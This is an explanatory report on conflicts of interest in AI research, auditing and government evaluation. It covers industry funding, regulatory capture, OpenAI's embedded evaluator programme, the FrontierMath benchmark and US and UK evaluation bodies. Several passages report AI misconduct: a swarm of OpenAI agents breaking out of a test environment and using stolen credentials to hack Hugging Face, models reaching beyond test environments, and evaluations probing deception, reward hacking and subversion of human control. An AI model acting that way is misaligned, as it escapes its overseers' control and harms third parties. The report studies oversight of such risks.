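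| Funder acknowledged | Papers | Share | Median citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 10% | 86 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit body only | 25,190 | 51% | 44 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 40% | 10 | 380 |

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent in the second row and 2 per cent in the third. Those figures match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, so the comparison is misleading because each group has a different threshold. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high impact, while one with public or non-profit money needed 893. Median citation counts are a fairer comparison, and company-funded papers still lead by about two to one. But the correlation between funding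 and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding explains 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the correlation squared, about 1.8 per cent.

Citations measure attention, which companies can earn by releasing useful tools, as Meta did with the paper that introduced PyTorch, a widely used software library. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than other papers cited them, but the tendency to cite within the group was even stronger in the other two groups.

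The data end in 2022 and leave out NeurIPS, a major AI conference, because the database did not include it. They also don't count free computing or salaries, so a paper by a company's own staff may appear in the bottom row if it acknowledges no funding.

The share of papers with company ties is much higher when measured by authors' employers than by acknowledged funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 27.65 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation. The yearly share stayed below 25 per cent from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36 per cent in 2022. About 11 per cent of the language papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's data acknowledged company money. The two studies cover different conferences and years, but much of the difference probably arises because company employees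 receive a salary and have no grant to acknowledge.

Company authors were most common at the most prestigious venues. They appeared on 35 per cent of papers at EMNLP, a leading language-technology conference, and on 18 per cent of workshop papers. This may be because companies do better work, because reviewers prefer their work, or both. Only 2.68 per cent of all the papers had only company authors, so most company involvement was in collaboration with universities. Bosten and Kleinberg treated every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they did not examine whether papers with company authors reached different findings.

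Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in the United States, Britain and Australia in 2022 and 2023 for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2024). Some had adjusted their research agendas to suit industry, and some had described their existing work differently to make it seem closer to what companies wanted. Several worried more about companies losing interest than about them interfering.

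Industry still influenced these academics when they had public funding, because national funders and universities rewarded partnerships with companies. An academic's promotion could depend on arranging such partnerships. A study that sorted papers into "company" and "public" funding would miss this influence.

Berman and colleagues do not say how many of the 90 interviewees changed their research agendas. The study recruited from six university networks that connect academics with companies and government, so the interviewees probably had more contact with industry than most academics. The interviews are good evidence that money affects which questions some academics ask, but not that any of them reported a smaller risk than they had found.

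### Control of data

A company can also influence research without paying for it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the technology industry differs from most others because its companies hold the data on how their products affect people, as well as much of the research money. Outside scientists need a company's permission to see its data.

Researchers who joined Meta's data-sharing programme, Social Science One, waited almost two years for data. After they had published several papers, the dataset turned out to lack nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but nobody outside the company could have checked the data against another source.

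Meta had more direct control over the studies of its effect on the 2020 American election. Its researchers worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company, and every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also used 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them before publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution.

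A later collaboration with Meta gave four outside labs data on teenage users but barred them from requesting the posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. Without access to the posts, even flawless studies by the outside labs could not detect that harm.

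Researchers who can see what users do, but not how the platform chooses what to show them, will tend to write about users. Some evidence supports this prediction. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed. Research with these ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. This pattern could reflect selection as well as restricted access, because scientists who already prefer to study users may find it easier to work with companies.

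The evidence on AI is thinner. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate labs publish fewer papers on generative AI than academic labs do, but dominate citations to work on safety and reliability. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate research tends to focus on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and less on problems in use, such as bias. *Brainrot* (2026) partly attributes the neglect of deskilling and addiction to industry's influence over academia, but describes this explanation as largely a perception that needs testing.

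The cost of research can produce the same neglect without anyone intending it. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon an experiment on how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A field short of money will therefore produce many automated tests and few studies of harm to users, whoever its sponsors are.

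People who work for AI companies do seem to discuss at least some risks. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all the interviewees from frontier companies reported regular internal discussions about AI systems that improve themselves. Academics described more scepticism, and one interviewee said that raising the subject in a university could cost funding. But a company that discusses a risk internally may not publish findings about it, and it may find it easier to talk about how powerful its product could become than about whether customers are addicted to it.

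### Two studies of regulatory capture

If companies influence research, they may also influence policy through it. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this regulatory capture only if industry influence caused a policy outcome against the public interest, which excludes both failed lobbying and lobbying that produces a good law.

Researchers conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and other organisations. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most. Experts chose agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

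Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about industry's influence. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard the first half of the definition is to apply. Experts who disagree about whether a law should put innovation or fairness first will also disagree about whether a weak law is a result of capture.

The interviews therefore record what informed people believed about influence on policy when the United States had hardly any rules for general-purpose AI. They provide less evidence about findings on risk. A former congressional staffer did describe the selection effect, saying that companies support people who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". This is plausible, but Wei and colleagues did not compare the conclusions of academics with and without company support.

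Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation, and the team listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, based on those discussions and earlier literature. The list includes lobbying, bribery, breaking existing laws, hyping technology and playing down harms. The team looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool that experts had collected, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

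The team found 249 instances of capture, with at least one in all but 11 of the articles (89 per cent). This share can't be generalised to all AI policymaking, because the team deliberately chose articles about AI regulation and results varied widely by source. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' pool but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters.

The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two team members read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanisms they could not agree on. Discussion can correct oversights, but another team might settle on different answers. The most common justification recorded for capture was that regulation stifles innovation. A company may say this to escape a useful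 law, but it may also be right about a bad one, and a news article rarely contains enough information to tell which.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* opens with the claim that AI companies influence policy with techniques like those of the tobacco industry. Birhane and colleagues are more cautious in the study itself, saying that their results do not address whether the mechanisms affected regulatory outcomes. They documented attempts at influence, some of them serious, but did not examine whether any risk assessment changed as a result.

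American agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and companies could in theory swamp them with technical evidence that officials cannot check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility by using language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

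This finding counts against the idea that companies submit large amounts of evidence to regulators through public comments. It doesn't rule out influence through private meetings, and a company with good access to officials may not need to cite much evidence. The number of citations doesn't measure their quality, and the study did not measure whether officials changed a rule in response.

### The charge against philanthropic donors

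Critics of AI safety research make a similar accusation against philanthropists who fear an AI catastrophe. They say these donors pay for the researchers, fellowships and think tanks that report the danger, and policymakers mistake a small network for a scientific consensus. Bo and colleagues cite critics who say that the field's ties to effective altruism have made its members think alike and excluded outsiders. One of those critics, Timnit Gebru, has also said that Google fired her over a paper on the faults of language models, so the same person can distrust both donors and companies.

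Some evidence supports the first part of the charge, that donors affect who takes part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the funder's staff helped choose the experts on the worried side. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said of a conference meant to unite AI safety and AI ethics that "the safety groups have money and presence". That is one person's impression of one conference, but it fits the complaint that donors have made one group of concerns more visible than another.

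The evidence that donors change conclusions is weaker. Philanthropic money also helped pay for reassuring work, such as the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk and the review in which METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low. These examples do not rule out an average tilt toward alarm, just as a few critical papers by company researchers would not rule out a bias in the companies' favor.

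A frightening report can reduce an AI company's sales or lead to stricter rules for it, but it does not increase a foundation's income. However, the people who work on the foundation's grants may have built their careers on the belief that the danger is real, and their jobs may depend on donors continuing to believe it. This is a conflict of interest even if nobody makes a profit, so donor-funded work is not a neutral standard for measuring company bias.

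Donors supported both studies of capture by companies. Birhane and colleagues name five philanthropic supporters of the lab that led their work. Wei and colleagues worked through RAND, an American policy research organisation, and credit "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming the donors. Their study covers only industry influence, although they acknowledge that other interests also have influence. None of this makes the findings wrong, but readers need to know who a donor is to judge its possible interest.

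Accusations of capture can serve the accuser's own interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, and the same caution applies to groups that compete for grants or attention. Counts that separate types of funder would help in assessing such accusations. Gnewuch and Ruas put public and non-profit funders in a single category, so their data don't show whether funding came from a government research council or a foundation concerned about human extinction.

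### What a direct comparison would need

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of company-funded, donor-funded and publicly funded AI risk assessments on the same question. Researchers could do this by collecting existing reports, as medical reviews do with drug trials. They would have to match the reports on the model version, the type of harm, the period and the date. They would also need to record free computing, privileged access and past employment, which acknowledgements often leave out.

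The people who score a report's conclusions should not know who paid for it, so someone would have to remove names and telltale details first. At least two people would have to score each report separately. In Birhane and colleagues' study, 35 articles had no matching codes, which suggests that the scoring rules would need a good deal of testing before use. Unpublished reports would remain a problem, since a company may have kept its most worrying ones private.

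There are probably too few comparable reports for this design. Suppose that half of donor-funded assessments reach a reassuring conclusion and that company-funded ones are 1.27 times as likely to do so, the ratio found for drug trials. The company-funded share would then be 63.5 per cent. Researchers would need about 210 independent assessments from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. METR's list of evaluations of particular models has fifteen entries.

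An experiment would need far fewer. Researchers could give qualified assessors the same file on an AI model and assign them at random to a company, a foundation or a government agency that had agreed to act as the client. Each assessor would estimate the probability of a specified harm and say whether the safety evidence was adequate. For a comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

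n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect size in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent threshold and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. If the effect were as large as the 0.85 that Murrie and colleagues found among forensic experts, 22 assessors in each group would be enough. An effect half that size would require 87, which would be difficult in so small a field but perhaps not impossible.

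This experiment would miss the selection effect, which in AI may be larger than the allegiance effect. The researchers could measure some of it by asking the assessors beforehand how dangerous they thought AI was and which of the three clients they would normally work for. If those who would accept only company work thought AI much less dangerous than those who would accept only donor work, selection alone could produce opposing reports.

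## Auditors hired by AI companies and evaluators inside government

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. The promise goes back to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and company executives signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.)

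*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

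The accord set no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The commitments are still voluntary, and they leave the companies most of the choices that could affect an auditor's conclusions.

| Matter | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
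|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment of the auditor | Each company hires one by 31 December 2026 | Who is qualified, and what makes an auditor independent |
| Standard | Minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027 | What the standards say, and whether the auditor must use them |
| Access | The auditor is to assess or monitor safety | Which models, records and employees the auditor may see |
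| Publication | The board committee receives the auditor's reports | Whether the public sees any of them |
| Timing | The committee should aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | When the auditor must finish |

The dates are in an awkward order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so auditors may judge the companies by rules the companies wrote together. Writing the rules gives the companies influence over the result before any auditor arrives, though the rules need not be weak, since the companies know their own systems best.

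The auditor's task also changed between the two documents. In September it was to assess whether the controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". These could be quite different jobs. An auditor might correctly report that a company's monitoring software ran every day and that staff answered every alert, without finding out whether the software would detect a model trying to deceive it.

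Nobody has announced a way to enforce these commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement morally binding and praised the companies' self-policing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

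### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Some of the clearest criticism of the accord comes from people who sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited checks of companies' AI controls against recognised standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, or might have helped to design the controls under review.

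Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also asks for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both commentators have a financial interest in such rules. Accreditation rules would bring work to firms already accredited and could keep out non-profits such as METR, which understand frontier models well but do not work like accountancy firms. Desai does acknowledge that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

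The first arrangements already support the complaint, whatever the interests of those making it. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. OpenAI has brought in four specialist AI research organisations to examine narrower questions, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents this programme as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Both arrangements could plausibly satisfy the accord's words "auditor or evaluator", but a reader could not sensibly compare the resulting reports.

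### Access, time and permission to publish

AI companies have usually decided which frontier models outside evaluators may test and when, and the evaluators have signed confidentiality terms in return for access. METR had access to OpenAI's o3 model for about three weeks before its release in April 2025, and warned in its report that it had done the work in a relatively short time. When METR reported on GPT-5 that August, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text.

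A short test for dangerous abilities is biased toward missing them. Evaluators who find a dangerous ability have shown that the model has it, but evaluators who find none may only have needed another week. A company that allows little time will therefore tend to receive more reassuring reports, even from evaluators with no obligation to it. This is a reason for evaluators to report how long they had and what they would have tried next.

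OpenAI's newer arrangements allow more time. A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two person-years if all six work full time. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task).

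OpenAI's terms for METR's planned assessment, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let METR set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. The largest run is a reasonable place to look for problems, but a finding of no problems would apply only to that run, not to everything OpenAI trains.

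Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies the internal workings of models. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, whatever its staff intend. OpenAI has published protocols for the programme that cover disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods.

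#### Employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of that. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally.

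Requiring approval in advance limits an assessor even if OpenAI never refuses a request. Employees who are worried about a model may not want their employer to know they have talked to an assessor, and those most willing to be on an approved list may have the least to complain about. Documents and test results would help, but they may not lead an assessor to a problem that nobody wrote down.

OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company set out in September. The delay is sensible for a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers, but it could mislead readers when the finding is about how well the company manages risk. Suppose an assessor discovers in March that a safeguard fails, the company repairs it in April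 and the report appears in May. If the report describes only the repaired safeguard, readers will think the company's own checks were better than they were. The report should also describe what the assessor found in March.

The best feature of Apollo's terms is probably the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers may still not learn what the employee said, but they will know not to treat its absence from the report as a good sign.

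### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Who funds a test can matter even when nobody disputes the scores. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that it kept private so that AI developers could not train models on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

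Some mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath had not known about OpenAI's involvement. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to use them for training.

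No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But the benchmark's credibility had depended on keeping the problems secret, and OpenAI, one of the companies competing on it, had the answers.

Epoch prepared a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such arrangements publicly.

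The holdout set gives outsiders a way to test for cheating. If a model had trained on the solutions, it should do better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 50 it did not. Suppose the two sets are equally hard and an honest model solves 25 per cent of each. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) = 0.067

A gap would have to exceed 1.96 × 0.067, or about 13 percentage points, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The holdout set would therefore expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it could easily miss a five-point gain from memorisation. A larger set would detect smaller gains.

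In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. The earlier figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power for each problem, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But the difference shows how much a sponsor can affect a headline score by choosing the test conditions, and why someone else should run the test too. Epoch could do this because it had kept control of the test after accepting the funding.

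### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees to explain the records. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of what those employees risk by helping.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the technical contact for two outside evaluators that looked into the attack.

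Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

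The researchers gave a different account in a public letter and in posts, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

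OpenAI says that the researchers mishandled sensitive information, and Korbak says that the complaint concerned his communication with METR. Both could be describing the same messages. They disagree about whether those messages broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced against anyone, or were a normal part of the work that somebody later found inconvenient.

The public evidence does not settle this. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers shared or which policy they broke, and it may have legitimate reasons not to. Both the researchers and the company have an interest in how people see the dismissal. It would help to know whether OpenAI had given Korbak written rules on what he could tell METR, and whether it had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety.

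The dismissals could affect later assessments even if they were justified. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about them had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs, and who do not know exactly what those colleagues did wrong, may tell evaluators as little as possible. This is a prediction, since nobody has compared what OpenAI's staff told evaluators before and after October. A company that wants frank answers could reduce the risk by writing down what employees may discuss with assessors and having someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that involves those conversations.

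The affair also influenced how people received OpenAI's embedded programme in November. Korbak told his followers that Altman had overpromised and that the company was quietly retreating. Korbak is not a neutral judge, because he lost his job at OpenAI, but researchers without that history made similar complaints about access.

### The American government's evaluators

A government evaluator does not need to keep an AI company as a client, but it still answers to someone. The main government evaluator in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models for safety and capabilities. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

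Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The same story says that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute is now acting director.

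The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises what a White House official told the news site The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. The White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

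The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up the AI task force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology.

Critics of the change fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen, since a president who wants America to lead in AI may value the centre's warnings about hackers but dislike a public report that an American company's best model is unsafe.

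No one has shown that the White House changed a finding. The reporting line alone is weak evidence of capture, because many honest government scientists work under political appointees. The end of publication is more worrying, because without the reports outsiders can't notice a change. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

#### A secret testing framework

CAISI also has a role in a wider testing scheme whose rules are not public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that Trump signed an executive order in June telling a group led by the National Security Agency to design the scheme. Participating developers let the government examine a model for up to thirty days before they release it.

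The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the public would not know which companies were taking part, who the evaluators were or what criteria they used. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a 9 September letter from AI policy advocates, welcomed the administration's efforts but asked Trump to release the framework. Secrecy is much easier to justify for a test that shows how to make a weapon than for the names of the companies or the general standard they must meet.

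Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects instead that the centre was never independent of industry. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has described itself as industry's main point of contact in government. It also concentrates on national security, so a model could pass its tests and still be bad for privacy. CAISI depends on companies for access and on officials for its money, leaders and permission to publish. This does not prove bias in either direction, but the centre has little protection from pressure if companies and officials ever want the same answer.

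Its budget is also small, at $10 million a year. American car safety regulators crash cars into walls, measure the damage and publish the results. An AI evaluation that stays private and depends on the developer's cooperation gives the public much less to check.

#### The UK AI Security Institute

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times as much money, which should let it test more models and compete better for staff. But it is not legally independent. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was not set up by an act of Parliament, so ministers can change its priorities or budget without passing a law. It has also relied on companies' agreement to test models before release.

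Ministers have already used some of that power. In February 2025 they renamed the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and said it would focus on serious security risks, not freedom of speech. The technology secretary said its work would not change. A government is entitled to set priorities for a public body, but the episode shows that a minister can narrow what an evaluator looks for without changing its results.

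The institute's staff are also better placed than CAISSI's to tell the public what they find, because the institute has regularly published research and evaluations. But publishing is only a practice, and a future government could end it as abruptly as CAISSI's reports ended.

### Proposals for more independent audits

Most proposals change only one or two of the three things that matter most here: who appoints the evaluator, who pays and who may publish.

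| Proposal | Who appoints | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified; reports go to the company's board committee |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The company may choose | Anyone, if payment does not depend on the findings | The evaluator, with full editorial control |
| Accredited auditors, as Desai suggests | The company, from qualified firms | The company | The auditor reports scope, limits and main findings; public release is a separate choice |
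| Pooled or government funding | Could still be the company | A common fund or taxpayers | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Assigned auditors, as in Gujarat | A regulator | A common fund | The regulator would have to decide |
| Evaluators under the 2026 bills | The government | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges companies a fee | The government, within any limits Congress sets |

Professional standards would help most with incompetence and undisclosed conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria and accept independent quality reviews. She points to a scheme, developed jointly by an American accountancy body and an AI certification company, that combines a standard examination of company controls with tests of AI agents every three months. Repeating the tests is sensible because models change too fast for annual audits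 to keep up. But the company still picks the auditor, so even an accredited firm may be influenced by wanting its contract renewed.

A proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels would help readers interpret audits by standardising what each kind can and cannot conclude. This would expose a company that bought a superficial audit and advertised it as a thorough one. The proposal recommends the first level, AAL-1, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also recommends that auditors look beyond single models at a company's security, internal use of AI and decisions about safety. The scale would not by itself change who chooses the auditor, and according to the proposal it also needs credible oversight of auditors, clear liability rules and many more people who can do the work.

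Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would end their dependence on the client for work and pay. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to expect that this would improve reports, but it tested the change only as part of a package that included checks on the auditors' work. The accord's signatories, one of which already favours pooled funding, could set up such a fund without waiting for a law.

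#### Evaluations required by law

Mandatory evaluation would remove the company's power to refuse access, but its effect would depend on how the rule is written. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require an evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity.

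Suppose the centre has three teams and each evaluation takes one team a month, so it can finish 36 evaluations a year. If companies submit 60 models in a year, 24 of them will reach the public without a finished evaluation. Companies could release these models without influencing any findings, and they could make the backlog worse by submitting many models at once.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress have since put forward three stronger proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A missed deadline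 matters less under such a rule, as long as the regulator's silence does not count as approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be there by law, unlike Apollo's team at OpenAI, which works there by agreement with the company. They could watch a model develop over months instead of first seeing it shortly before release. Bank supervisors have long worked inside large banks, and their experience suggests that people who share an office with a company for years can come to see its problems as the company does, so an agency would need to rotate its evaluators. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, which would give companies a reason to want an honest audit. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

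All three bills would put the new regulator in the same department as CAISSI and give it powers that CAISSI lacks, but a legal right to inspect companies would not protect the regulator from White House pressure. To provide that protection, Congress would also need to secure the regulator's budget, limit the grounds for dismissing its head and require it to publish its findings, except for dangerous details.

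## Expert panels on AI convened by governments and the United Nations

Governments also ask outside experts to summarise the evidence on AI instead of testing models themselves. Three such efforts differ in almost every choice that could affect their conclusions. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group wrote ethics guidelines in 2018 and 2019. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began in 2023 at Britain's request. In February 2026 the United Nations appointed a scientific panel of forty people, which Bengio also co-chairs.

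| | EU expert group | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The European Commission | The British government, as host of a summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who chose the authors | The Commission | The chair, whom Britain had chosen | The Secretary-General proposed them and member states voted |
| Who wrote the text | The 52 members | More than 30 writers | The 40 members, with help from UN staff |
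| Who had the last word | The members, by negotiation | The chair and the writers | The members, by broad consensus |
| How readers see dissent | A footnote on one topic | Under the 2024 rules, footnotes or an appendix for government nominees | A general disclaimer |

### The European Commission's expert group

The group worked for nine months and published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*. Members from lobbying associations brought industry's total to 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics. An employee of the software company SAP held one seat, a trade association that represents SAP held another, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board.

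Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines" that Europe should never cross with AI. Their list included scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, covert AI systems, and research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger says that industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the document. The final version refers to "tensions" between ethical principles, which developers should weigh and document. In slides for the European Parliament three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated".

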